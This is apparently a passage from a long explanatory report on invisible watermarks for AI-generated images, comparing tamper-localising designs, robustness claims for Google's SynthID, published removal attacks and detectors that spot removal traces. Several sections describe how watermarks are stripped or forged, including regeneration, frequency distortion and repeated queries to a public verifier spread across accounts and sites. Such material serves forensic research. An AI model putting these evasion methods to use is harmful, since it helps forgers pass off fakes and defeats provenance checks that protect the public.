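| Features learned by a neural network | 98 | 100 | 78 | 49 | 100 | 6 |
| JPEG-style frequency statistics | 95 | 100 | 93 | 81 | 99 | 14 |
| How quickly fine detail falls off | 79 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 26 | 26 |
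| Noise residuals | 67 | 100 | 10 | 14 | 98 | under 1 |
| Distance from real photographs, in pixel values | 64 | 91 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

The noise-residual method subtracts a denoised copy from the picture, as camera identification does. It was among the hardest to defeat without inside access, but it identified only two-thirds of untouched pictures correctly. None of the 14 methods was both accurate and robust against every attacker.

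Forgery was much harder than removal. With a substitute system, the best forgery rate against any method was 26%. An attack that scrambled the result at random would hit the chosen generator about 9% of the time (one in eleven), so most of these forgeries did little better than chance. With full access, however, forgery succeeded almost every time against four methods, so an insider could frame a particular company.

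The success rates for the two more knowledgeable attackers are somewhat overstated, because Yao and Juarez tried each attack at several strengths and counted a success if any strength worked. An attacker who can't query the real system wouldn't know which version to release. A wrong attribution also doesn't make a picture look like a photograph, and Yao and Juarez note that a separate test for AI-generated images might still catch the picture.

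The researchers did not test whether the attacks left detectable traces. They propose this as future work and suggest that such traces could prompt a closer inspection. In its March 2026 summary of the study, the University of Edinburgh describes the attacks as leaving no visible evidence. The changes were small, with LPIPS scores below 0.05, but a picture can look presentable and still carry detectable traces, as the JPEG disguises did.

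How well such a detector would work probably depends on the attack. Calculated pixel changes are unusual in ordinary pictures, and Evennou and Kijak's classifier detected a watermark remover that works in a similar way. Light blurring and resizing are harder to identify as attacks. An analyst may well be able to show that somebody resized a picture by a few per cent, but people often do that to fit pictures onto web pages.

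### What the defender had to know or keep

The triangle test requires the most preparation. Alice needs the camera, or a reliable fingerprint from it, and copies of the photographs that Eve might have used. A newspaper that receives the forged picture can't run the test without her help. With the fragile fingerprint, Alice doesn't need to search through old photographs, but she has to keep her raw files private and avoid publishing near-lossless JPEGs.

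The keypoint detectors need only the suspect picture and some knowledge of how many keypoints a given texture normally produces, so anyone can use them on a picture of unknown origin. But an attacker can also run them and revise a forgery until it passes. Attackers can't do this with the fragile fingerprint, even if they understand exactly how it works, because without the raw files they can neither reproduce the fine pattern nor check how close they have come.

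Identifying a generator requires sample pictures from every candidate generator, and works best if attackers don't have the identification system. Yao and Juarez doubt that forensic analysts could keep their methods secret. A detector for erased fingerprints would also need examples of attacked pictures.

A company that watermarks its images is in some ways in Alice's position, since it holds a secret key and could keep copies of the images its models produce. The detectors that researchers have built to spot watermark removal use neither the key nor such copies, so an attacker who obtains a detector can test an image on it before releasing the image.

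## Watermarks designed to reveal damage

A company that controls a watermark can design it to show damage. It can embed two marks, a robust one that survives ordinary processing and a fragile one that breaks. A file with only the robust mark has evidently been altered. A single mark can also provide evidence of damage, because a verifier's score that is too low to pass may still show that a watermark was present.

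### The music industry's paired marks

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, wanted music devices to refuse pirated songs. Between 15 September and 8 October 2000, it invited the public to break six of its technologies, including four audio watermarks. Craver, McGregor and colleagues (2001) describe in *Reading Between the Lines* how they broke all four. They gave up the prize money, which came with a confidentiality agreement, so that they could publish. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports that an SDMI lawyer then warned them that publishing could lead to legal action.

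SDMI had released little about how the watermarks worked, so Craver and colleagues inferred their purpose from an earlier call for proposals. A device was supposed to accept a watermarked song only if compression had not degraded it, which would require two marks. A robust mark would survive compression and identify the song as protected. Damage to a second, fragile mark would show that someone had compressed the song.

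In one of the four technologies, Craver and colleagues found pairs of faint echoes between 8 and 16 kilohertz. The delays changed about 50 times a second in a repeating pattern. Compression discards much of the detail at those high frequencies, so they are an odd place for a mark that has to last. The researchers suggested that the echoes might be the fragile mark and that weaker activity they noticed at lower frequencies might be the robust one, but they could not confirm either guess.

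For each watermark, SDMI supplied one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. Entrants had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded. SDMI's automatic checker accepted the team's entries for all four watermarks. Whether the attacks had damaged the sound remained in dispute, although the entries for one watermark also passed a test with expert listeners.

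Craver and colleagues saw another way to defeat the screening. A pirate could leave the robust mark alone and repair the fragile one after compression, so that the song appeared never to have been compressed. The challenge could not test this because the checker accepted only files with no detectable watermark.

### Four possible results

A verifier that looks for both marks can get four results.

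| | Fragile mark intact | Fragile mark broken or missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust mark present** | Marked and apparently unaltered, unless someone repaired the fragile mark | Marked, then altered |
| **Robust mark absent** | Someone probably removed the robust mark selectively or added a fragile mark | Never marked, or both marks destroyed |

The design is meant to produce the top-right result, which shows that a marked file has changed but not why. SDMI could treat any compression as a violation, but a photo-sharing site that compresses every upload would itself break a very fragile mark.

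The bottom-left result should be rare, because ordinary processing ought to break the fragile mark before the robust one. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) notes that finding the fragile mark does not guarantee that the robust one is present. It favours a single mark that software checks for at every pixel, so that any region recognised as marked also carries the owner's message.

Paired marks expose failed or partial removal much better than complete removal. If a removal method destroys both marks, the file gives the same result as one that was never marked, and only evidence from outside the marks, such as signed metadata, could distinguish the two.

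### A hidden picture that shows where the damage is

In an image, a fragile mark can also show which part has changed. *EditGuard* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) spreads a 64-bit code across the whole image to identify the owner, and also hides a second picture, which can be a solid blue rectangle. A neural network embeds the blue picture so that each part of it depends almost entirely on the pixels at the same position in the photograph. If somebody replaces a face, the recovered blue picture is damaged where the face was and intact elsewhere. The software marks a pixel as changed if a colour value differs from the original blue by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

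The blue picture has to tolerate some processing, or EditGuard would flag every compressed copy as edited. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to recover the blue picture after JPEG compression and added noise, but never trained it on edited images. They then tested it on edits made with an inpainting tool, which fills a selected area with generated content. EditGuard scored 0.966 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of edited pixels it found with the share of flagged pixels that were edited. The best conventional detector scored 0.694, even after the researchers had retrained it on such edits. JPEG compression at quality 70 lowered EditGuard's score only to 0.920, and the software still read 97.7% of the owner's bits correctly.

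These edits left the rest of the watermarked picture untouched. But many generative editors rebuild the whole picture, even if the user asks for a change in one corner. *OmniGuard* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by much the same group, reports that EditGuard read only 61.7% of the owner's bits correctly after an inpainting model had regenerated the image. Under EditGuard's rules, an unreadable owner's code means that the picture either never had one or has been severely altered throughout.

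Zhang and colleagues noticed that generative editing does most of its damage when the model compresses the picture into its internal description and decompresses it again. For OmniGuard, they therefore trained the owner's code to survive that step, without running the slow generation process, and the code's accuracy after regeneration rose to 98.8%. After edits that changed a whole picture, OmniGuard could still read the owner's code and tended to flag the entire image as tampered with. An investigator who saw both results would know that a watermarked picture had been drastically altered.

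Hiding a whole picture also lowers image quality. Adding the blue picture to EditGuard's owner code roughly tripled the squared error that the watermark introduced. *High-Fidelity Face Content Recovery via Tamper-Resilient Versatile Watermarking* (2026) criticises EditGuard and OmniGuard for carrying so much location data, and instead uses the owner's signal to locate edits.

### What survives when an editor rebuilds the picture

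In *ReliaGuard*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared several of these systems on 900 edits. They had an image generator change a selected area, then made two versions of the result. For one, they pasted only the edited area back into the watermarked picture. For the other, they kept the generator's entire output, including the rebuilt background.

The comparison included *StableGuard* (2025), which builds the watermark into an image generator's decoder, and GenPTW, which embeds it in the generator's internal description of the image. The table gives the results as percentages. Overlap is the area that was both edited and flagged, divided by the total area that was edited, flagged or both.

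| System | Overlap, edit pasted back | Overlap, picture rebuilt | Background flagged, picture rebuilt | Owner's bits correct, picture rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditGuard | 82 | 16 | 100 | 54 |
| StableGuard | 98 | 17 | 95 | 50 |
| GenPTW | 91 | 16 | 99 | 99 |
| OmniGuard | 86 | 0.5 | 0.3 | not comparable |
| ReliaGuard | 95 | 86 | 1 | 100 |

EditGuard flagged the whole of each rebuilt picture, so it scored 16%, the average share of the picture that the edits covered. It also read the owner's bits at close to the chance rate, as it would with unmarked pictures. StableGuard located pasted edits almost perfectly but lost both marks when the generator rebuilt the picture.

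GenPTW was equally useless for locating the edit, but its result is much better evidence that the picture was changed. It read 99% of the owner's bits correctly and found damage almost everywhere, a combination that an unmarked photograph would not produce.

In Wang's test, OmniGuard flagged almost nothing, not even the edited area, although Zhang and colleagues had reported that it tended to flag the whole image after global edits. The two studies used different editing tools, which may explain the different results. If the owner's code survived in Wang's test as well as in Zhang's, OmniGuard would have labeled a rebuilt picture as marked and undamaged.

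ReliaGuard's location mark is designed to be less fragile. Wang and colleagues adjust it for each picture until it survives a generator's compression and decompression. They also train the software that reads it to distinguish a local edit from a general weakening of the mark. This makes the watermark more visible. ReliaGuard's average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 32.7 decibels, compared with 46 to 50 for OmniGuard in the same study (higher is better).

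The change also makes ReliaGuard less useful for detecting removal. Since a rebuilt background no longer counts as damage, a picture that someone had only passed through a generator would probably look intact. That is harmless as long as the owner's code survives. But only 91% of the code's raw bits were correct after the rebuilding in this test, and error correction fixed the rest. A harsher regeneration could cause more errors than the correction can fix, and the picture would then look unmarked.

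Other designs place both marks inside the generation process. *TAG-WM* (2025) puts them in a diffusion model's starting noise. *Dual-Guard* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts one in the noise and the other in the model's finished internal description of the picture, mainly to detect forgery. A forger can estimate the starting noise of somebody's picture and reuse it with a different prompt, and the new picture then carries the victim's watermark. *Dual-Guard* detected all 2,400 such forgeries tested, because the noise mark always passed but the second mark matched the victim's record in only half of its bits, as expected by chance.

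Dual-Guard also detected at least 99.9% of the edited pictures and raised false tampering alarms on 0.1% of untouched ones. But it needs a stored reference of about 64 kilobytes for each image, and someone has to specify which record to check. Its maps of the edited areas were coarse, flagging 54% of the picture on average when only 13% had changed. Xie and colleagues did not test attackers who knew the system's internal workings.

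### Reading both ends of the score

Even a system with only one watermark can get more from its verifier than a pass or a fail. *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023) proposed a two-sided test that treats an unusually low match count as suspicious, as well as an unusually high one.

Suppose the watermark has 256 bits. Each bit that the verifier reads from an unmarked picture should have an independent 1/2 chance of matching the watermark, so the average number of matches is 128 and the standard deviation is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A count of 166 is 38 above the average, or 4.75 standard deviations, and chance produces a count at least that high only about 1.2 times in a million. A count of 90 is equally far below the average and equally unlikely, but a one-sided test would report only that there is no watermark.

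An attacker with a copy of the decoder, the network that reads the bits, can produce such a low score by calculating a faint change to the picture that flips every bit. This turns m matches into 256 − m, so a picture that matched in 250 places now matches in 6. Jiang and colleagues proved that, provided the test could detect the original, this attack always evades the one-sided test and never evades the two-sided one, because the new score is as far below 128 as the original was above it.

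Adding a test for unusually few matches barely raises the upper cut-off. At a false-positive rate of at most one in 10,000, a one-sided test requires at least 159 matches, while a two-sided test requires either at least 160 or at most 96. Anything that escapes the two-sided test also escapes the one-sided test at the same cut-off, so *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024) uses the two-sided test as the harder target for its attack.

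A count far below 128 is also better evidence of intent than one near 128. Compression and blur make bits unreadable, which moves the count towards 128. A much lower count requires changing bits that the verifier can still read. Few innocent edits would do that, although inverting the colours might if a watermark stores its bits as lighter and darker patterns.

### Near misses

If 64% of the bits match, the average that Evennou and Kijak measured after one removal method, the count is about 164 of 256. A one-sided test with a false-positive rate of one in a million requires 167 matches, so it would not detect the watermark. But an unmarked picture would match 164 or more bits by chance only about four times in a million. If each bit has a 64% chance of being correct after removal, a count of exactly 164 is about 29,000 times as likely after removal as in an unmarked picture.

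Dual-Guard's noise mark is a more extreme example. It has 64 bits, and Xie and colleagues set the passing score at 99.5%, so a single wrong bit is enough to fail. About one in 280 quadrillion unmarked pictures would match 63 or more bits by chance. More than a third of the pictures edited with DiffEdit failed. Scores for edited pictures remained concentrated near 100%, though, so many of the failures were probably near misses that still proved the mark had been there.

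A near miss is much weaker evidence when the watermark is short. For a 30-bit watermark, 64% agreement is about 19 matching bits, and random bits would match at least that many about one time in ten.

Some attackers are likely to produce pictures that only narrowly fail the watermark check. Jiang and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot see how the verifier works but can submit pictures and get a yes or no. The attacker starts with a badly degraded copy that fails the check, then gradually moves it back towards the original while making sure it still fails. The less the attacker changes the picture, the closer its score is likely to stay to the threshold. A company could therefore publish only the strict verdict and privately examine pictures that fall just short of the threshold.

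A near miss still does not show whether the damage was deliberate. The calculation also assumes that scores for unmarked pictures centre on 128. Jiang and colleagues justify this by supposing that the provider picks the watermark at random. But a provider may pick one watermark and use it for every picture. If the decoder tends to read similar bits from all unmarked pictures, their average score against that watermark might be 135. One unmarked picture in several thousand would then score 164 or more by chance, instead of four in a million.

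### Why an attack that reaches 50% escapes

Jiang and colleagues also designed an attack that defeats the two-sided test. The attacker picks a random 256-bit message and alters the picture until the decoder reads that message instead of the watermark. A random message agrees with any fixed watermark in about half its bits, so the attacker does not need to know the watermark.

The match count then has almost the same distribution as it does for an unmarked picture, with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 8. Any rule based only on the count will flag attacked pictures about as often as unmarked ones, even if it uses a lower threshold or adds a second one at the other end of the range. Regeneration can produce the same result even when the attacker isn't aiming for it.

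A verifier can make it harder to remove a watermark with small changes. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) add different random noise to many copies of a picture and use the median share of matching watermark bits as its score. They can then calculate a limit that the score cannot fall below if changes to the picture are small enough. If that limit is above the detection threshold, an attacker has to change the picture more to remove the watermark. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, such as those that regeneration usually makes.

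Once the watermark detector's score is no better than chance and any fragile mark is gone, only traces of the removal remain. Yang and colleagues included pictures with EditGuard's marks in the training data for their removal detectors.

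## Robustness claims for generative image watermarks

Removal traces matter only if attackers can defeat the watermarks that companies use, and Google's SynthID is the main test case because of its scale. A company that calls its watermark robust could mean that it survives ordinary processing, such as compression and cropping, that it survives a determined attacker who never sees the verifier's results, or that it survives one who can keep submitting attempts until the verifier no longer detects the watermark. Surviving ordinary processing is only weak evidence that a watermark would survive either kind of attacker.

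### SynthID's scale and its public detector

Google launched SynthID in August 2023. In May 2025 it began letting selected journalists, media professionals and researchers check files for the watermark through a portal, described in Google's *SynthID Detector*. Google later let anyone check images, as announced in its *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. A free public website followed on 7 October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented the site as a way to identify content made with the AI tools of Google and its partners.

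The partners are OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). Google said it had marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023 and was handling over a million checks a day in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* puts the total in May 2026 at just over 100 billion, which implies growth of roughly half a billion items a day.

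The website labels an image either "detected" or "not detected". Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that, according to the website's FAQ, heavy editing can degrade the signal, a negative result doesn't rule out AI, and no signal is completely robust. The FAQ and terms give no accuracy rates. The main source for those is the 2025 paper by Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

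### What Google measured

Google trains SynthID's two networks, the encoder f and the decoder g, on pictures x that it has altered in some random way τ, such as by compressing or rotating them. The aim is to minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1),

where ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, +1 stands for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked". The encoder may not change a picture by more than a fixed perceptual distance.

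Training for average performance prepares the decoder for typical alterations, but an attacker looks for the worst one. Gowal and colleagues also formulate this worst-case problem, and they describe the training it requires as "largely unsolved".

They tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of ordinary processing. The table compares the percentage of marked pictures detected by SynthID-O, by StegaStamp, an influential neural watermark from 2020, and by two watermarks from Meta, at an average false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last three columns show results for the most severe processing in the test.

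| Watermark | All processing, random strength | All processing, severe | Geometric changes, severe | Combined changes, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98 | 99.72 | 99.97 | 98.06 |
| WAM (Meta) | 91 | 83 | 76 | 56 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 89 | 77 | 52 | 31 |
| StegaStamp | 72 | 67 | 16 | 27 |

This is strong evidence that SynthID-O survives ordinary processing, although Google chose the 30 kinds of processing and did not publish the same figures for the version it uses in its own products. The choice of processing greatly affects the result. *Hide&Seek* (2026) found that StegaStamp remained fully detectable after most of the manipulations tested, but in Google's test StegaStamp survived severe geometric changes only 16% of the time.

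SynthID-O achieved its robustness while adding the fewest visible flaws of any system in Google's test, and StegaStamp added the most. Google showed human raters 1,000 generated pictures, with and without each watermark, and asked them to look for flaws.

### What Google claims about attackers

Gowal and colleagues consider attackers with very different levels of access. Some can only submit images to the verifier and see the results, while others have the decoder itself, or copies of the same image with and without the watermark. Possible attacks include calculated pixel changes, changes computed using a substitute decoder, and regenerating the image.

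Google's stated goal for SynthID is to make attacks by people without inside access too expensive to carry out at scale, and it does not claim that removal is impossible. It tried to defend against stronger attackers than it expected to meet, and it checked that SynthID withstood weak, off-the-shelf regeneration methods. Google's paper mentions internal tests against attacks but gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how close Google came to its goal.

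A SynthID watermark contains a message that can identify the model or customer that produced the picture. If the picture is heavily altered, the decoder may match it to several messages. Gowal and colleagues note that the number of matching messages often indicates whether someone has tampered with the picture. The public website does not report this number, but Google could examine it privately, as it could near misses.

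They are less hopeful about recognising attacks directly and write that earlier attempts to detect and filter adversarial inputs were ineffective. The research they cite studied attackers who adapted their inputs to get past such filters, and did not test removal detectors.

Google can also update the decoder after an attack becomes known. The updated decoder might then find watermarks that the earlier version missed in existing pictures, but only if the attack left some of the watermark in place.

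### Why noise can guarantee removal

*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2023) proves that regeneration can leave too little of a watermark for any decoder to find. The method converts a picture into a model's internal description, adds random noise to it, and has the model reconstruct a picture from the result.

The proof compares a picture x with its watermarked copy x_w and assumes that the Euclidean distance between their pixel values is at most Δ. Converting the two pictures into internal descriptions multiplies that distance by at most L, so the descriptions are at most LΔ apart. The attacker then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the description. If σ is large compared with LΔ, the two descriptions become hard to tell apart.

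The reconstruction step can't help the decoder, because it works only from the noisy description and cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. For a test with false-positive rate α, the share of watermarks it detects is therefore at most

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − LΔ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If LΔ equals σ, no test with 1% false positives can detect more than about 9% of the watermarks. The limit covers every possible decoder, including ones that nobody has invented yet and ones that use the secret key. But if LΔ is three times σ, it rises to 75% and the attacker gains little assurance.

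The theorem's guarantee of removal comes entirely from the noise, and the generative model only repairs the image afterwards. Unlimited noise would destroy the image along with the watermark. Zhao and colleagues also proved that a model able to restore a noisy unwatermarked image will do nearly as well with the watermarked version, so the quality of the result depends on how good the model is.

An attacker can't easily confirm that the guarantee applies to a given picture, because Zhao and colleagues calculate L from both the marked and unmarked versions, and the attacker has only the marked one. For neural networks, L could in principle be far above 1, and a designer could shape a watermark to exploit that. The proof also does not strictly cover the attack variant that uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the picture, because the noise in that variant depends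 on the picture. The variant still removed watermarks well in practice.

In experiments on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures, regeneration removed three older watermarks more than 99% of the time. Only a diffusion model with substantial noise removed StegaStamp, which changes the picture more. Tree-Ring, which shapes a picture from its starting noise, remained detectable at least 99.4% of the time after every attack tested. Such watermarks are called semantic because they change how the scene looks while keeping its general content. A Tree-Ring picture differs so much from its unmarked counterpart that the theorem gives a useful limit only at noise levels that would also destroy much of the picture.

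The theorem is less favorable to SynthID because Google has worked to keep the watermark's changes too small for people to notice, and a smaller Δ needs less noise to hide. But Google has not published Δ for SynthID, so outsiders cannot calculate how much noise the theorem would require.

The theorem also leaves open whether the removal is detectable. The proof compares two pictures that have been through the same regeneration and shows that a test can't distinguish the one that once had a watermark from the one that didn't. It doesn't compare a regenerated picture with an untouched one, so a detector could identify every regenerated picture without contradicting the theorem.

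### An attack that needs no knowledge of the watermark

Zhao and colleagues recommended semantic watermarks as the better defence. Within a year, *UnMarker* (2024) presented what it called the first practical attack on them. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, worked on the paper.

The UnMarker attack is based on the premise that every generative image watermark must be invisible and must survive cropping and reduced resolution. According to Hengartner in the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, a watermark can meet both requirements only by subtly changing how pixel intensities vary across the image, from gradual shading to fine texture. An attacker can disturb that variation without knowing which scheme a company uses, or whether the image has a watermark at all. UnMarker looks for unusual frequencies and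 distorts them, without needing access to the decoder or its output.

This argument explains why one attack can work on many schemes, but it doesn't prove that the attack works on all of them. The evidence for how widely it works is experimental. The university reports that UnMarker succeeded more than half the time on different AI models, including those using SynthID and Stable Signature. UNU's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense* reports that detection of SynthID fell from 100% to about 21%, and that the most resistant watermark in the study was still detectable 43% of the time.

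UNU's article is mistaken to describe any detection rate below 50% as no better than chance. A verifier that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures would flag 1% of attacked pictures by chance, so rates of 21% and 43% are well above chance. The remaining detections matter more to attackers who post many pictures. Someone who posts a single fake has about a four-in-five chance of escaping a verifier that catches 21%, but someone who posts ten has less than a 10% chance that all of them escape, if the results for different pictures are independent.

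*DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival attack, reports that UnMarker noticeably lowers picture quality and takes up to five minutes per image. At that speed, one machine would need more than nine years to remove the watermarks from a million images. Google could therefore still meet its goal of making attacks expensive at scale, but the delay would hardly hinder a forger who wants one convincing picture of a politician.

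*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) retested UnMarker on Tree-Ring and found that much of its success came from cropping the image. With cropping, Tree-Ring was detectable in 18% of UnMarker's outputs, compared with 56% of images redrawn by OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. Without cropping, UnMarker was less effective than GPT-4o. According to the study, cropping helped because Tree-Ring depends on where things are in the image. This part of UnMarker's success may therefore reflect a weakness of particular watermarks more than a universal one.

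The paper by Gowal and colleagues came out 17 months after the first version of UnMarker. It does not cite the attack or report a test against it.

### Contests and newer attacks

By 2024, benchmarks had begun to include deliberate attacks. WAVES, released that year, tested watermarks against regeneration and adversarial changes as well as plain distortions. Also that year, a public contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked entrants to remove invisible watermarks without spoiling the images. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that the winners used regeneration to remove several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that entrants who knew the watermarking method but not its key removed watermarks more effectively than those who knew neither.

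*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* also describes a simple attack that adds a second watermark to the picture. Adding a watermark and removing one are nearly the same mathematical task, so the second watermark can overwrite the first. This can leave an unusually clear trace, because the picture now has a watermark that its maker never added. An investigator with the matching decoder could find that watermark, but would still need other evidence of an earlier one.

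OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, after the GPT-4o test. An attacker who now uses OpenAI's image tools to redraw a picture and erase someone else's watermark may get back one with a new SynthID mark.

*MarkNull* (2026), which removes watermarks by changing a picture's internal description, is the most direct recent test of SynthID. The study ran several attacks on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and used the Gemini app to check whether SynthID was still detectable. The watermark resisted one attack but failed badly against the more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise success rate. If 18 had escaped detection, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Still, UnMarker and *MarkNull* both defeated SynthID often using different methods, so the failures are unlikely to have come from a flaw in one experiment.

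*MarkNull* attributes SynthID's weakness to Google's decision to add the watermark after generation. Building the mark into generation may help, but it isn't sufficient. *WaveMark* (2026) notes that advanced attacks also make watermarks in a model's starting noise less reliable. It adds a safety margin to decoding so the message can survive some damage.

### Stronger watermarks

*SERUM* (2026) introduces a watermark for pictures from diffusion models and reports one of the strongest robustness results for a new watermark. At a 1% false positive rate, the verifier detected more than 99% of marked pictures after each of four removal attacks. It detected 90.8% and 88.5% after two more aggressive forms of regeneration, and 58.2% after the most destructive attack in the test. Two competing watermarks, RingID and GaussMarker, withstood light regeneration, but their detection rates fell sharply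 under aggressive regeneration.

SERUM's verifier was not trained on these attacks, so the results should carry over to some others. But the attackers had not adapted to SERUM, and the NeurIPS contest suggests that knowing the method would help them. The test also allowed ten times the false-positive rate that Google used for SynthID-O, which makes detection easier.

Other watermarks are designed to resist a specific attack. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) aims to withstand UnMarker by combining two types of watermark. If it succeeds, an attacker might distort the picture more heavily, which would probably make the removal easier to detect.

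### Attackers who can query the verifier

None of the attacks on SynthID described so far needed the verifier's answers while removing the watermark. In the query attack that Jiang and colleagues described, the attacker uses those answers to find out how much of the original picture they can restore before the watermark becomes detectable again. This can produce a cleaner picture than an attack without the answers.

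SynthID's public website makes this a practical concern. Gowal and colleagues described a verification service for trusted testers and recommended limiting how fast anyone could query a decoder. Now anyone who signs in can use the website. Google still caps daily checks and bans bulk checking by software, according to Rijo. But OpenAI's verification page also checks images for SynthID, so Google's cap doesn't limit an attacker's total number of queries.

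A yes-or-no result gives an attacker less information than a score. The detector that Google introduced in 2025 also highlighted the parts of a file most likely to contain the watermark, which would show an attacker where to concentrate. The new website highlights these parts only for video and audio.

The website also keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours. If slightly different versions of a picture have similar signatures, Google could notice someone submitting one version after another and detect an attempted removal without analyzing the finished picture. However, an attacker could spread the uploads over several days, accounts or websites. Google has not said it uses the signatures this way.

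Researchers have begun to design watermarks to resist attackers who have access to the detector. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) assumes an attacker who can send it pictures in batches. Neither Google's SynthID paper nor the website's documentation includes a measured success rate against such an attacker, so there is no published basis for claiming that SynthID would survive one.

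### A missing measurement

The tests of UnMarker, *MarkNull* and SERUM, like those of Zhao and colleagues, measured whether a verifier could still find the watermark. Most also measured picture quality, often by comparing the attacked picture with the original. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a classifier to separate attacked pictures from untouched ones for several removal methods, but none of these other tests included that step.

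Good quality scores can't replace that test, since the JPEG disguises looked presentable and still left traces. UnMarker deliberately distorts a picture's frequencies, which forensic detectors have long examined for signs of editing. Its 79% success rate against SynthID therefore measures only how often it defeats the verifier. It could succeed much less often against a platform that also looked for traces of removal.

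## Six removal methods, each with its own detector

Goonatilake and Ateniese tested whether UnMarker and five other removal methods leave detectable traces, which earlier studies of UnMarker had not done. They trained a separate detector on each method's outputs. When set to flag about 1% of clean images, every detector flagged more than 99% of its own method's outputs. The two main limits on this result are that each detector was trained on the method it was tested on, and that UnMarker's trace became much harder to detect after the kind of compression that images undergo online.

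### How the experiment worked

The main collection contained 157,984 pictures from five sources: mixed real-world images, abstract art, other artworks of varying sharpness, photographs of single objects, and AI-generated pictures with a watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese split it into two halves with no pictures in common. They used one half as the clean images and put the other through the removal method.

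A detector trained only on untouched pictures and removal outputs might learn to flag anything that looks processed. To prevent this, the researchers applied a randomly chosen ordinary operation to each of 20,000 pictures from each class. The ten possible operations were cropping, rotation, resizing, JPEG compression, reduced colour resolution, fewer colour levels, colour shifts and three kinds of smoothing. Since compressed pictures appear in both classes, the detector can't use compression alone to tell the classes apart.

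Each detector was a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, retrained to sort pictures into two classes. The researchers chose an ordinary network to see whether finding the traces required anything special. The network shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 224 × 224 before examining it, so it works with less than a fifth of the original pixels. About 70% of the pictures were used for training, another 15% for checks during training and for setting the threshold, and the rest for the final test. Every version of a picture stayed in the same group, so a detector could not score well by remembering pictures from its training.

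Four of the five sources contain no watermarked pictures. In most training examples from the main collection, the removal method therefore had no watermark to remove, and the detector could only learn what the method does to a picture. In separate runs on watermarked pictures, Goonatilake and Ateniese measured how often the methods removed the watermark.

### Results for the six methods

In the table below, WatermarkAttacker is the regeneration attack by Zhao and colleagues, and NFPA stands for Next Frame Prediction Attack. The threshold in the last column is stricter than in the main test and allows one false positive per 1,000 clean images.

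| Method | How it alters the picture | AUROC | Detected at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | Searches for pixel changes that disrupt likely watermark signals | 0.9998 | 99.8% |
| WatermarkAttacker | Adds noise and reconstructs the picture | 0.9994 | 94.6% |
| CtrlRegen+ | Rebuilds the picture from noise, with guidance to preserve its layout | 0.9999 | 99.0% |
| NFPA | Infers a model's internal description of the picture, shifts it and regenerates | 0.9994 | 93.7% |
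| Boundary Leakage | Does the same, exploiting what the verifier's decision boundary reveals | 0.9995 | 98.8% |
| Watermarks in the Sand | Repaints dozens of small patches, one after another | 0.9979 | 96.2% |

At the main threshold, the detectors caught between 99.09% and 99.95% of outputs, missing between one in 110 and one in 2,000. Outputs this detectable can still look clean to a person. *Vanishing Watermarks* reported no obvious consistent artifacts in its cleaned images, but it did not train a detector on them.

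The methods differed far more in how well they removed the watermark than in how easily they were detected. The most effective removed it from every picture and the least effective from only 1.1%, yet the detectors caught both almost every time. The detectors evidently respond to the processing, whether or not it removes the watermark. Detecting the least effective method has little practical value, because the verifier would still find the watermark in about 99 of every 100 outputs. The method's 99% detection rate is also weak evidence that successful removal can be detected. A version strong enough to work would probably alter the picture more and be at least as easy to detect, but that rate doesn't establish this.

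The result for Boundary Leakage needs the most caution. The attack code was not public, so Goonatilake and Ateniese used about 10,000 outputs released by the attack's creators and generated their own clean set with the same image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. The two sets could differ in subjects, prompts or generation settings, and a detector could use any such difference to tell them apart. The removal rate for this method also comes from the attack's creators, whereas Goonatilake and Ateniese ran the other five attacks themselves.

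The figures in the last column are less precise than they look, because very few clean images determine a threshold this strict. In an earlier version of the paper, the detector for NFPA caught 62% of outputs at 0.1% false positives, compared with 94% now. That earlier threshold depended on six clean images, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 50% to 89%. For two other methods, the threshold depended on only two clean images. Detection rates at 1% false positives were much more stable.

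### All three conditions on one picture

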